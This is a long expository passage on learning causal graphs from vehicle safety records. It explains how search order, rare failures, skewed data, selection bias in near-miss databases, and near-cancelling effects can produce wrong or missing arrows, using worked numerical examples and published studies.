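*Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 25 possible DAGs for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that scored a million graphs a second would need more than 130,000 years to score all the ten-variable graphs.

A cleverer method can skip most of the graphs, but this has limits. Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2012), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, prove that finding the best graph is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems with no known fast method. The result holds even with unlimited data and at most three causes per variable.

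The proof uses distributions with hidden variables. Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald therefore object in *Embracing Discrete Search* (2025) that it doesn't apply when the data-generating distribution matches a DAG that has few arrows and includes only the measured variables. In that case, a manageable number of tests or score calculations is enough, given unlimited data. Chickering and colleagues mention similar exceptions but doubt that real problems often qualify. Driving logs may well not qualify, since they can easily omit a common cause such as the load on the onboard computer.

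### Exact search

An exact search is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring graph without scoring every graph. *Improving the Scalability of Optimal Bayesian Network Learning* (2012) explains the usual method. Every DAG has at least one variable that causes none of the others. The best graph therefore consists of such a variable, with its best set of causes, attached to the best graph on the remaining variables. The program starts with no variables and works upwards, storing the best result for each subset of variables, and ten variables have only 1,024 subsets.

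But each additional variable doubles the number of subsets of variables. *A simple approach for finding the globally optimal Bayesian network structure* (2012) gives a practical limit of 32 variables, which need over 16 GB of memory. *An Efficient Procedure for Computing Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2024) reaches 28 variables using memory alone and would need the disk for a 29th. The lane-change graph has 48 variables, so the 2012 method would need about 65,000 times as much memory as it does for 32.

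Column order can't change the best score an exact search finds. It can affect which of several equivalent graphs the program prints, so the analyst should report the whole equivalence class.

### Hill climbing on three variables

For larger problems, many analysts use hill climbing, which changes one arrow at a time. In the earlier collider, dropout → late braking ← worn brake pads, the car brakes late exactly when at least one cause is present. Suppose dropout occurs on 200 of 1,000 drives and worn pads occur independently on 100, so both occur on 20.

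Suppose also that when both directions of a new arrow score the same, the program draws it from the earlier column to the later one. The table shows each step under two column orders and how much it raises the BIC score.

| Step | Dropout, late braking, worn pads | Late braking, dropout, worn pads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dropout → late braking (+329.4) | Late braking → dropout (+329.4) |
| 2 | Worn pads → late braking (+253.2) | Late braking → worn pads (+139.1) |
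| 3 | Stop | Dropout → worn pads (+110.6) |
| 4 | | Stop |
| Total | 582.6 | 579.1 |

The first arrow scores the same in either direction because the two graphs are equivalent, so the column order determines its direction. In the first run, it happens to point the right way. Adding worn pads as a second cause of late braking then raises the score by 253.2, compared with 139.1 for the opposite arrow, so the data determine this arrow's direction and late braking becomes a collider.

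In the second run the first arrow is backwards. Both directions of the second arrow now gain 139.1, so the column order again determines its direction. The resulting fork implies that dropout and worn pads are independent among late-braking drives, which is false. Hill climbing adds a third arrow to account for the dependence. An engineer reading the finished graph would conclude that late braking makes sensors drop out and that dropouts wear out the brake pads.

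The true graph scores 3.5 points higher, so the score did not cause the error. The program would have to reverse two arrows in the wrong graph, which does not raise the score, and then delete the false one. Hill climbing stops before the first reversal. Tabu search, a common variant, also tries changes that leave the score the same or lower it, so it can sometimes get past this point.

### How large is the effect?

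Kitson and Constantinou (2022), in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, measured the effect of column order using 16 known networks with 8 to 109 variables. They simulated between 10 and 10 million records and compared three orders. The best order puts every cause before its effects, the worst is the reverse, and the third is alphabetical. They scored each learned equivalence class against the true one using F1.

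The table shows the average changes in F1 for hill climbing with between 1,000 and 1 million records.

| Change | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Worst to best column order | +0.412 |
| Alphabetical to best column order | +0.215 |
| 100 times as many records | +0.161 |
| BIC to BDeu | +0.028 |
| BIC to BDs | +0.038 |
| BIC penalty multiplied by 5 | −0.080 |
| α in BDeu raised from 1 to 5 | −0.004 |

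Switching from alphabetical order to the best order therefore helped more, on average, than collecting 100 times as many records. Nobody can choose the best order without already knowing the causes, so an analyst could get this improvement only by luck.

The comparison is a little uneven because it sets the full range from the worst column order to the best against ordinary changes to the score and penalty. The small average effects of those changes can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Sample size matters more when there are few records. Between 10 and 1,000 records, a hundredfold increase raised F1 by 0.360, while going from the worst column order to the best raised it by 0.166.

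The effect varied greatly between networks. With many records, the difference between the best and worst orders was over 0.5 on four networks, including Asia and the weather-forecasting network Hailfinder, but much smaller on three others. On Hailfinder with 10,000 records, column order decided the direction of 15 of the first 16 changes. The first eight arrows all joined separate pairs of variables, so nothing showed which way any of them should point.

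Checking the graph's fit to the data is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the fit varied much less between column orders than the structure did.

The other six algorithms were less sensitive to column order. Going from the worst to the best order raised F1 by 0.278 for Tabu, by about 0.26 for two hybrid methods, and by between 0.02 and 0.10 for three methods based on independence tests. The ranking of the algorithms also depended on column order, since hill climbing beat all the others with the best order but lost to Tabu with random orders. Kitson and Constantinou cite a study on reducing accident rates in oil and gas companies as one practical use of such algorithms.

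### HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable

One solution is to break ties using an order calculated from the data. Kitson and Constantinou (2025), in *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms*, do this in three steps:

1. Sort the variables by the score each would have with no causes. If two are equal, compare their average scores with each other variable as the only cause, and then, for categorical data, their counts of each value.
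2. Run hill climbing once with this order and once with its reverse, and keep the graph with the higher score.
3. List that graph's variables with causes before effects, and use this list to break ties in a final run of hill climbing or Tabu.

In the brake-pad example, the first order (worn pads, dropout, late braking) leads to the true graph, while the reverse order leads to the false link. The method keeps the true graph because it scores higher.

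They tested the method on 17 categorical and 7 continuous networks, with 100 to 100,000 records. For each combination of network and sample size, they made 25 copies of the data with the columns, rows and variable names shuffled. On categorical data, the method reduced the standard deviation of Tabu's F1 across the copies from 0.083 to 0.0035 and raised its average F1 from 0.443 to 0.498. It also raised hill climbing's average F1 from 0.384 to 0.451. Tabu-Stable took about 68% longer than Tabu.

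The remaining instability came from duplicate columns, which no calculation on the data can tell apart. Safety data could easily contain such columns. For example, if two warning lights come on during the same three drives and no others, their columns are identical.

On continuous data, both methods became completely stable, but Tabu's average F1 fell from 0.562 to 0.528 even though its BIC score improved. The learned graphs already had too many links and, on average, scored higher than the true graphs, so a search that found higher-scoring graphs could easily produce less accurate ones.

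A stable method makes the same choice every time, but that doesn't mean the data support it. If the data fit both directions of an arrow equally well, making the method stable doesn't change that.

### PC and PC-Stable

Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, found a similar problem in PC. When PC tests whether two variables are independent, it saves time by conditioning only on variables still linked to one of them, so wrongly deleting one link can prevent a later test.

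Their example has five variables, renamed A to E here. The tests correctly indicate that B and D are independent given A and C, but wrongly indicate that C and D are independent given A and E. If PC tests B and D first, it correctly deletes the link between them, then wrongly deletes C–D. If it tests C and D first, C is no longer linked to D. A is not linked to B either, so PC can no longer use A and C as the conditioning set for B and D. It never runs the test that would have removed B–D, and the graph has two errors instead of one.

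PC-Stable records which variables are linked at the start of each round and uses that list until the round ends, so the order of the columns can't affect which links remain. It can still affect their direction. With a different order, the search may find a different separating set for the same pair of variables, and so reach a different conclusion about whether there is a collider. Two colliders may also require opposite directions for the same link, and the software may then keep the direction it processed last.

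Column order had a large effect in data on 5,361 yeast genes with only 63 records. Across 25 random column orders, PC found about 5,000 links each time. About 1,500 links appeared in every run, and about 2,000 appeared in half of the runs or fewer. PC-Stable found 2,086 links, including every link that appeared in all 25 PC runs. Colombo and Maathuis also used the PC graphs to predict which genes have large effects on others, and checked the predictions against experiments that deleted genes. Previously published predictions from the original column order were clearly better than chance (p < 0.001), but predictions from some of the random orders were no better than guessing.

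Few safety datasets have so many variables and so few records. In simulations with 50 variables and 1,000 records, PC and PC-Stable found links about equally well, and most of the remaining dependence on column order was in the directions of the links.

Colombo and Maathuis also describe versions that direct a collider only if all, or most, of the separating sets agree. Adding a rule that marks conflicting directions instead of choosing between them makes the whole result independent of column order. But these versions direct very few links, only about 90 of the 2,086 in the yeast graph.

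Despite its name, PC-Stable can give different results when the order of the columns changes. In tests by Kitson and Constantinou, its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.037 on categorical data, although *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) lists it among methods that ensure order-independence. The number of links did not vary, so the instability probably came from their directions.

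### Searching classes, random starts and gradients

GES should also be insensitive to column order, because it moves between equivalence classes and doesn't have to choose between equivalent graphs. Kitson and Constantinou tested a faster version, FGES. Its standard deviation was only 0.0018 on categorical data and zero on continuous data, where it had the best average F1, 0.685. But it was the slowest method on categorical data, and it did not finish some of the larger problems within three hours.

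Another way to escape a dead end is to search again from a different starting point. Wienöbst and colleagues' FLOP algorithm searches over causal orders of the variables. After each search, it makes a few random swaps in the best order so far and searches again from there. On simulated data from the Alarm network, it found the correct equivalence class in 2% of cases with no restarts, 74% with 20 and 82% with 100.

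The initial order of the variables matters too. On a chain of 50 variables, FLOP was among the worst methods when it started from a random order. When it started with strongly correlated variables next to each other, it found the correct class in 72% of cases, even without restarts. An analyst who uses random starts should therefore report the number of starts, how the program chose them, and the random seed.

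More restarts can't correct a misleading score. On dense graphs with 25 variables, FLOP found the correct class in 56% of cases after 500 restarts, and an exact search found it in only 58%.

Methods that use numerical optimisation, such as NOTEARS, don't have to break ties by column order, but they can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Where they stop can depend on the starting values, the step size and the stopping rule. There is less evidence on how much these settings matter. Wienöbst and colleagues compared FLOP with DAGMA, a method of this type, and found that FLOP's graph had a lower value of the quantity DAGMA tries to minimise, so DAGMA had not found the best solution by its own measure.

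### Shuffling the columns

The simplest check is to shuffle the columns, run the algorithm again and compare the results. This needs no new data and no knowledge of the true graph. An analyst might do it 25 times, as Kitson and Constantinou did, and record the score and equivalence class each time. If a link appears in some runs but not others, the search is getting stuck, and the analyst could try restarts or a different algorithm. If only a link's direction changes, the safety case shouldn't cite the graph as evidence for that direction.

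When a method uses a score, the analyst should keep the highest-scoring graph rather than the most common one. In the brake-pad example, four of the six possible column orders lead to the true graph. The two that begin with late braking lead to the false link, but the analyst can identify these results by their lower score.

HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable pass this check automatically, unless there are duplicate columns. To find out which arrows depend on a tie, the analyst has to reverse the program's tie-breaking order and rerun the search.

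## What do rare failures and skewed records do to the graph?

Even a search that always finds the highest-scoring graph depends on the records used to score it, and safety records are usually lopsided. Failures are rare, perhaps 20 in 10,000 drives. Other variables can be uneven too, such as a fault code that appears on one drive in a thousand. People also often choose which drives to keep based on how they ended, so a database may hold only accidents or near misses.

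Rare failures, uneven variables and choosing records by outcome are all called skew, but they affect the graph differently. Rare failures mostly lead to missing arrows. Uneven variables can lead to missing or false arrows, depending on the score. Choosing records by outcome creates links between unrelated causes, and adding more records chosen the same way only makes those links look more certain.

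### Twenty failures in 10,000 drives

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 drives end in a failure, and that a condition A, such as a particular software version, holds on 1,000 of the drives. If A makes no difference, about 2 of the 20 failures should occur under A. With BIC, an arrow from A to failure costs ½ ln 10,000 = 4.61, so it appears only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than that. The gain is

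Σ n · ln(n/e),

where the sum runs over the four combinations of A and failure, n is the number of drives in each, and e is the number we would expect if A and failure were unrelated.

If 7 of the 20 failures occur under A, the gain is

7 ln(7/2) + 13 ln(13/18) + 993 ln(993/998) + 8,987 ln(8,987/8,982) = 4.55,

and BIC leaves the arrow out. Yet the failure rate is 0.70% under A and 0.14% otherwise, nearly five times as high. With 8 failures under A, the gain is 6.24 and the arrow appears.

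Now suppose the engineers collect a million drives, but there are still only 20 failures, 8 of them under A, and A still holds on a tenth of the drives. The penalty rises to 6.91, which exceeds the gain of 6.22, so the arrow disappears. The extra 990,000 safe drives add almost no evidence about A, but they still raise BIC's penalty because it depends on the total number of drives.

The table shows the net change in the log score when the arrow is added, for BIC and for BDeu with α = 1.

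| Failures under A, out of 20 | BIC, 10,000 drives | BIC, 1 million drives | BDeu, 10,000 drives | BDeu, 1 million drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.50 | −4.80 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| 2 | −4.61 | −6.91 | −2.24 | −2.24 |
| 7 | −0.05 | −2.37 | +2.09 | +2.07 |
| 8 | +1.64 | −0.68 | +3.76 | +3.74 |

BDeu hardly responds to the number of safe drives, and it includes the arrow when 7 failures occur under A. But it also includes the arrow when no failures occur under A, because of how it treats empty cells. Even if A is irrelevant, there is about a 12% chance that no failures occur under A.

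An independence test would keep the link with 7 failures, since the p-value is about 0.003. But Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, show that the power of an independence test, its chance of detecting a real dependence, depends on the number of rare events, not the total number of records. In one example, they kept 100 events and increased the total from 200 records to 2,000, with the average of a measured variable 0.2 standard deviations higher for events than for non-events. By a standard calculation, the power of a test at the 5% level rises from about 29% to 50%, and adding more non-events can't raise it above 52%. If half of the 2,000 records were events, the power would be over 99%.

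### What a missing edge means

A missing arrow from A to failure therefore doesn't show that A is safe. Suppose A makes failures five times as likely. With 20 failures in 10,000 drives, BIC favors adding the arrow only if at least 8 of them occur under A, which has a 43% chance of happening. With 20 failures in a million drives, the threshold rises to 9 and the chance drops to 26%. With 40 failures in 20,000 drives, the chance of BIC favoring the arrow is 82%.

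An engineer can learn more from a range than from the presence or absence of an arrow. With 7 of 20 failures under A, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two failure rates runs from about 1.6 to 13. With 2 of 20, the number we would expect by chance, it runs from 0.1 to 4.2. Data with no sign of an effect are therefore compatible with a fourfold increase in risk. Anyone who leaves A out of a safety argument should quote the upper end of this range and explain why an increase of that size would be acceptable.

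The problem gets worse when an algorithm conditions on other variables. Three yes-or-no variables divide the drives into eight groups, with an average of 2.5 failures in each. Averin and colleagues explain that such sparse tables greatly reduce a test's power.

### What experiments on imbalance have found

Few studies have directly measured how imbalance affects learned graphs, and some of them cover only mild cases. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) tested variants of PC on data from different contexts and found that an imbalance factor of 1.5 made false links only slightly more common. This result offers little reassurance for the example above, where safe drives outnumber failures by 499 to 1.

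In *Bayesian Structural Learning for an Improved Diagnosis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), the researchers looked for the cause of a powertrain failure that occurred in very few vehicles. They started with over 3,000 features, built a network of about 1,800 variables, and used a genetic algorithm to reduce it to four features, which they checked with domain experts. The experts could judge whether those four made sense, but this kind of check does not show how many causes the network missed.

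*SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) provides better evidence, from real vehicle logs containing 29,100 types of error code and 474 types of failure. Its method uses a neural network that predicts the next code in a sequence, and checks whether seeing a particular code changes the predicted probability of a failure. Experts had marked 69% of the causes the method reported, but it found only 48% of all the causes they had marked. Both figures are weighted averages over all the types of failure, so if the weights reflect how common each type is, the results for the rarest could be much worse.

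Older algorithms could not finish on the full data within three days, so Math tried five of them on a reduced set with only the 500 most common codes and 500 sequences. None of the five found a correct cause. Any given code and failure occurred together so rarely that the tests classified almost every pair as independent.

Math also warns about logs in which some events are over-represented, for example because of where the sensors are. The neural network then learns the rare events badly, so the method misses arrows that involve them. The resulting graph "appears high-precision but silently omits rare-but-critical failure chains". A fault code could look harmless because the vehicles used for training rarely logged it.

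This warning is hard to reconcile with another passage in Math, which describes a tendency to miss arrows as desirable in safety-critical settings because false positives do more harm. That may be true for a mechanic deciding which part to replace, but a missing arrow is usually worse than a false one for an engineer choosing tests.

### BDeu and uneven variables

Kitson and colleagues report in their survey that BDeu's response to α depends heavily on the sample size and on how skewed the probabilities are. According to Ueno's analysis, α should be small when the probabilities are skewed and large when they are nearly uniform. Safety data often contain both kinds, such as a rare failure and an operator's choice between two equally common routes, but α has a single value for the whole graph.

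Kitson and colleagues also describe work by Correia and colleagues (2019), who measured the range of α over which the learned equivalence class stays the same. They considered a range from 0.1 to 4 reasonably wide. None of their 15 real data sets had enough records to produce a range that wide, and in 11 of them the range did not include the popular value α = 1.

Variables that never change, like the two warning lights that BDeu linked after five drives, are an extreme case. Kayaalp and Cooper (2013) show in *A Bayesian Network Scoring Metric* that BDeu's preference for such a link grows with the number of records. At α = 1, the odds in favour of the link are about 5 to 1 after 1,000 drives and 15 to 1 after 100,000. Analysts can avoid this by removing constant columns.

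Almost constant columns are harder to deal with. If two faults each occur once in 1,000 drives, on different drives, the odds are still about 1.2 to 1 in favour of a link. If each occurs 10 times in 10,000 drives, again never together, the odds are about 1.5 to 1 against. As with the 20 failures, the result depends on the number of rare events.

### When the database holds only near misses

Selection bias occurs when a record's chance of entering the data depends on what the record contains. Suppose sensor dropout and worn brake pads each affect 10% of 10,000 drives, independently. A near miss occurs on 1% of drives with neither problem, 20% with one, and 50% with both. The manufacturer keeps only the near misses.

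| | All drives | Near-miss database |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout and worn pads | 100 | 50 |
| Dropout only | 900 | 180 |
| Worn pads only | 900 | 180 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 81 |
| Share with worn pads, among drives with a dropout | 10% | 22% |
| Share with worn pads, among drives without a dropout | 10% | 69% |

In the database, worn pads are much less common when there was a dropout. This is the collider pattern from the driving example, with near miss as the collider. An arrow between dropouts and worn pads raises the log-likelihood by 57, and the BIC penalty for it is only 3.1, so the algorithm will add it. The reader might then wrongly conclude that dropouts protect the brakes.

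The near-miss variable cannot help explain the link between the two causes, because it has the same value in every record. The causes would remain independent in the database only if their effects on the chance of a near miss multiplied exactly. Each cause alone multiplies the 1% baseline chance by 20, so together they would have to multiply it by 400, giving an impossible 400%.

Road-safety researchers have studied a similar problem in accident records. They often compare drivers responsible for a crash with drivers who were in one but not responsible, and treat the second group as typical of everyone on the road. Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues (2016), in *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology*, show that this comparison does not give the true effect of a factor such as alcohol if the records include only severe crashes and the factor affects speed. Drunk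 drivers tend to drive faster, which makes their crashes more severe, so they are over-represented even among drivers who did not cause their crash. This makes alcohol look less dangerous than it is.

In *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer*, Dufournet (2018) calculates how large selection bias could be, using assumed effects rather than measurements of real drivers. The true odds ratio differs from the one in the accident records by up to fivefold. A factor that cuts the odds of speeding to about a seventh or less can appear to increase the risk of causing a severe crash when it actually reduces it. There is no bias if the factor has no effect on speed, or if speed has no effect on which crashes enter the records.

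### Algorithms that allow for selection

Cooper (2013), in *A Bayesian Method for Causal Modeling and Discovery Under Selection*, a paper that dates from 2000, adds a variable S to the graph that is true for every record in the data and false for every case left out. The analyst also gives a prior for how other variables affect S. For the left-out cases, only the value of S is known, so the score adds up the probabilities of everything that might have happened in them:

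P(D | M) = Σ_H P(D, H | M),

where M is the graph, D is the known data and H is one possible set of values for the missing cases. In Cooper's example, a town has seven people, and the data cover the three who visited a clinic for fatigue. There are five variables, so the other four people have 20 unknown yes-or-no values, and the sum has 2²⁰ terms, or about a million. If the size of the town is also unknown, the score has to add up over the possible sizes as well.

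Cooper proves that calculating this score is NP-hard in general, but there are shortcuts, such as including in the sum only the variables that affect S directly or indirectly. Cooper also points out that analysts can't avoid the problem by restricting their claims to the selected records. Dropout and worn pads have no causal connection even among near misses, so a graph that links them is wrong about that group too.

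With S in the graph, selection alone can explain the whole pattern in the near-miss records, so the graph no longer needs a link between dropout and worn pads. But a graph with the link can fit the same records equally well, so the result depends on the prior for how drives enter the database. The analyst should be able to defend that prior.

FCI uses independence tests and doesn't need a model of how the selection works. Kitson and colleagues explain that its graphs have several kinds of link. A two-headed arrow means that neither variable causes the other, as happens with a hidden common cause. A plain line means that each variable affects the other or affects selection. In PC's graphs a plain line means that the direction is unknown, so a reader used to PC could miss this sign of selection bias. With only the two columns in the near-miss database, FCI would keep the false link but mark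 both ends as undetermined, so the graph would not present it as a cause.

FCI searches for the graph of all the variables. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) presents an algorithm, LoCaLS, that searches only for the direct causes and effects of one chosen variable, while allowing for hidden causes and selection. LoCaLS would suit an engineer interested in a single type of failure, but the data must include drives without that failure, because no algorithm can learn what makes a failure more likely from records that all contain it.

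Some methods can recover the directions of the arrows when a fixed rule decides which records to keep, such as storing a drive only if the car brakes harder than a set limit. Qiu, Montagna and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias*, use the fact that such a rule removes part of the distribution but only rescales the rest. If p(x) is the probability density of all drives, then for the drives that remain,

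log p(x | kept) = log p(x) − log P(kept).

The last term is a constant, so the slope of the log density is the same as before. The CHess method infers the graph from how this slope changes. It assumes that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, and it fails if all the functions are linear and the noise is Gaussian. LiNGAM's guarantee does not hold on such data.

CHess can be used without knowing the rule, but the rule has to be deterministic. The method would not apply to the near-miss database, because drives with the same problems may or may not produce a near miss, and its yes-or-no variables have no slopes. Slopes are also hard to estimate near the cut-off.

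Selection can skew experimental data too. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) points out that drug trials usually enrol patients who already have the disease, and that app developers test changes only on existing users. Ignoring this selection leads to wrong graphs. The paper offers an algorithm that separates the situation in which people were selected from the one in which the experiment took place. A manufacturer that tests a repair only on cars returned with a fault has a similar problem.

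### Oversampling, weighting and simulated failures

People often deal with rare failures by copying them until they are as numerous as the safe records. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) describes a refinement that creates new failures by mixing the values of similar real ones. It was designed for classifiers, which must recognise failures, and where missing one is often much worse than a false alarm. A causal graph has a different purpose, and copying records makes chance patterns look like strong evidence.

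For example, suppose that A has no effect but 3 of the 20 failures occur under it instead of the expected 2. Chance alone would put three or more there about a third of the time. On the original 10,000 drives, BIC correctly omits the arrow between A and failure. If the analyst copies the failures until there are 9,980 of them, the arrow's gain in fit rises to 58, while BIC's penalty for adding it is only about 5. BIC then omits the arrow only if exactly 2 of the 20 original failures occurred under A, so it adds a false arrow about 71% of the time. SMOTE's new records also come from the same 20 failures, though they are not exact copies. SMOTE mixes the values of real records, which places the new ones on straight lines between them and can create relationships that were not in the data.

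The opposite approach is to keep every failure but only a sample of the safe drives, as in a medical case-control study. Huang and colleagues propose a test that uses a small subset of the non-events and has almost the same power as one that uses them all. In the example with 7 of 20 failures under A, suppose we keep 200 safe drives, of which 20 are under A. The gain falls from 4.55 to 3.95, so we have slightly less evidence than before. The arrow appears only because the penalty falls further, from 4.61 to 2.70.

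Sampling by outcome also brings back selection bias. If the manufacturer in the earlier example adds an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary drives to the near misses, worn pads occur on about 19% of the drives with a dropout and 30% of those without, so the false dependence is weaker but still there. Cooper's method can handle such a sample by giving S three values, for failures, safe drives and omitted drives.

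A simpler solution is to weight each safe drive by the number it represents, which restores the original proportions on average. With 200 safe drives out of 9,980, each counts as about 50. But the score may then treat each one as 50 separate drives' worth of evidence. Suppose two unrelated conditions each hold on 20 of the 200 safe drives. They should coincide on about 2 drives, but about one time in eight they will coincide on 4 or more. If they coincide on 4, an arrow between them raises the log-likelihood by about 1.0, which is too little for BIC to add it. With the weights, the gain is about 51, and BIC adds the false arrow. The analyst should use the weights to estimate probabilities, but use the real number of drives to decide how much evidence there is.

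Engineers can also simulate as many failures as they want and set conditions from outside. But the simulated failures will reflect only the causes that the simulator's designers included. Suppose that nobody knew about A, so it has no effect in the simulator, and 20 of 200 simulated failures occur under it. When the engineers add these to the real data, in which 7 of 20 failures occurred under A, the total is 27 of 220. The gain from the arrow drops from 4.55 to about 0.6, so the simulated failures have hidden the evidence in the real ones. If the designers had built in an effect of A, the algorithm would find it, but this would not be independent evidence that the effect exists. It is safer to learn one graph from the real records and another from the simulated ones, and to investigate any arrow that appears in only one of them.

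## Would more data settle the graph?

An engineer with too few real failures could wait for the fleet to log more drives. That would reduce some of the problems described so far, but others would stay the same or get worse.

More data weakens the influence of a prior, but slowly. With α = 100 and 100 drives, BDeu favours a false arrow between two unrelated faults by about 28 to 1. With 10,000 drives in the same proportions, the odds are about even, and with a million they are about 36 to 1 against the arrow. Even the large Adult data set had too few records to make α irrelevant. More data also reduces sampling noise, provided the new records include more of the rare events.

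The direction of an arrow within an equivalence class gets no clearer, however many records there are.

### When more data makes the graph worse

Suppose again that nobody logs the load on the onboard computer, and that it is overloaded on 10% of drives. On those drives the sensor drops out half the time and the car brakes late half the time, independently of each other. On all other drives, each happens 5% of the time. Dropout has no effect on braking, but late braking occurs on 29% of the drives with a dropout and 7.5% of those without. If the counts match these rates exactly, a false arrow between the two changes the score as follows:

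| Drives | Gain in log-likelihood | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,626 | 5.8 |

BIC correctly leaves the arrow out with 100 drives but adds it with 1,000, and no amount of further data will remove it. Engineers who know that dropouts come before braking would then predict that a second sensor will cut late braking from 9.5% to 7.5% of drives, when it would not change the rate at all. More drives would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong prediction.

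A shared trend can do the same. *A comprehensive study on causal discovery between degradation paths* simulates two performance measures that decline independently as a machine wears, and applies six algorithms to data from one to ten machines. All six linked the two measures in the raw data, regardless of the number of machines. Both measures fall over time, and the algorithms treated successive readings as independent records. Replacing each reading with the change since the last one removed most of the trend. LiNGAM and two versions of NOTEARS could then correctly find no link between the measures, given data from between two and eight machines.

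### What consistency promises

An algorithm is consistent if its probability of giving a wrong answer approaches zero as the number of records grows without limit. GES is consistent under the assumptions in Chickering's proof. PC can also be consistent, but only if the analyst lowers the significance threshold as the data grow. At a fixed threshold of 0.05, a test on two unrelated variables produces a false link 5% of the time, no matter how many records there are.

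Consistency doesn't tell an engineer how many records are enough. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, distinguish two versions of it. If errorₙ(P) is the probability of a wrong answer from n records when the true distribution is P, then

- pointwise consistency means that, for every P, errorₙ(P) → 0;
- uniform consistency means that sup_P errorₙ(P) → 0, where sup_P is the worst case over all P.

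Under pointwise consistency, the number of records needed can depend on P, which the analyst doesn't know, while under uniform consistency one number is enough for every P. The uniform version counts overlooking an effect as a mistake only when the effect is above some chosen size, since any test can miss a tiny one.

Robins and colleagues prove that if a hidden common cause is possible, no useful test for a causal effect is uniformly consistent, even if faithfulness holds and the analyst knows the time order. The proof covers Bayesian methods and scores as well as independence tests. Measuring more variables doesn't help as long as a hidden common cause remains possible. If the time order is unknown, uniform consistency can fail even without hidden variables.

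### Two effects that nearly cancel

Their example concerns smoking and disease, but the same numbers work for a car. Suppose that an automated driving mode makes trips riskier. Drivers use it mostly on easy roads, which are safer, and nobody logs the type of road. Let Z be how easy the road is, X how much the driver uses the mode and Y the risk of the trip, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1:

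X = aZ + noise, Y = bX + cZ + noise.

The correlation between X and Y is b + ac. With b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, it is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0, so the mode looks harmless. Faithfulness rules out exact cancellation, so an analyst who assumes faithfulness can take a zero correlation to mean that the mode has no effect. But faithfulness still allows c to be arbitrarily close to −0.8. The last column of the table gives the number of trips needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at a threshold of 0.05.

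| c | Correlation | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.18 | 240 |
| −0.78 | 0.018 | 24,000 |
| −0.798 | 0.0018 | 2.4 million |
| −0.7998 | 0.00018 | 240 million |

The mode is equally dangerous in every row. For any fleet size, some value of c makes the correlation too small to detect. With a million trips and c = −0.798, the analyst would more often than not detect no correlation and conclude that the mode is safe.

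A Bayesian might reply that such a close cancellation is very improbable, and Robins and colleagues agree that this matters. With a fixed, smooth prior, the cancellations that could still mislead the analyst become less probable as the records accumulate. But the posterior settles only if the analyst also thinks it reasonably likely that there is no hidden common cause. If that probability is small enough relative to the sample size, the posterior never settles either way. For the driving mode, that probability should be small, because many things affect both where people use the mode and how risky the trip is.

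### How often do effects nearly cancel?

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, measured how common near-cancellation is when there are no hidden variables. They generated 10,000 random graphs at each of several densities, with linear equations and arrow strengths drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For each graph, they found the weakest correlation that the graph did not force to be zero, including correlations conditioned on other variables. With ten variables and an average of two links per variable, this correlation was below 0.1 in nearly every graph, below 0.01 in about 90% and below 0.001 in about 70%. By the calculation used for the driving mode, detecting a correlation of 0.001 takes nearly 8 million records.

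A correlation can be this weak even if the arrows are not. Suppose fog, dropout and late braking are continuous quantities with equal noise. Fog affects dropout with a strength of 0.25, and fog and dropout each affect late braking with a strength of 0.5. Fog and dropout are then uncorrelated given late braking, because 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0, so PC deletes the link between them. Fog is not a direct cause of both dropout and late braking in any of the graphs PC returns, so the analyst would have no reason to adjust for fog when predicting the effect of a second sensor. Knowing the time order prevents this mistake, because the analyst does not need to condition on late braking when testing for a link between two earlier variables.

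The risk grows with the size of the graph. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds on the share of cases in which at least one correlation that PC relies on is no larger than 0.01:

| Variables | Links form a tree | Links form one ring | One variable affects another through all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 17% | 44% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 77% | over 99.9% |

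For a tree with p variables and a cut-off of λ, the bound is 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1). Removing the weak arrows greatly reduces the problem in trees, but makes hardly any difference when there are many parallel paths, because strong effects can cancel too.

Arrow strengths in real systems aren't spread evenly from −1 to 1. Uhler and colleagues point out that the problem would be worse if more strengths were near zero and milder if more were near −1 or 1. Engineered systems add another difficulty because many controllers are designed to cancel disturbances. A good cruise control holds the same speed uphill and downhill, so the road's slope and the car's speed look unrelated in the log.

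### Stronger assumptions

One response is to assume that near-cancellations do not occur. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes 2012, dating from 2003) proposes two ways to do this. One is λ-strong-faithfulness, which assumes that every correlation the graph does not force to be zero is larger than some fixed λ. Standard algorithms such as PC are then uniformly consistent if there are no hidden common causes. But this assumption also rules out weak arrows.

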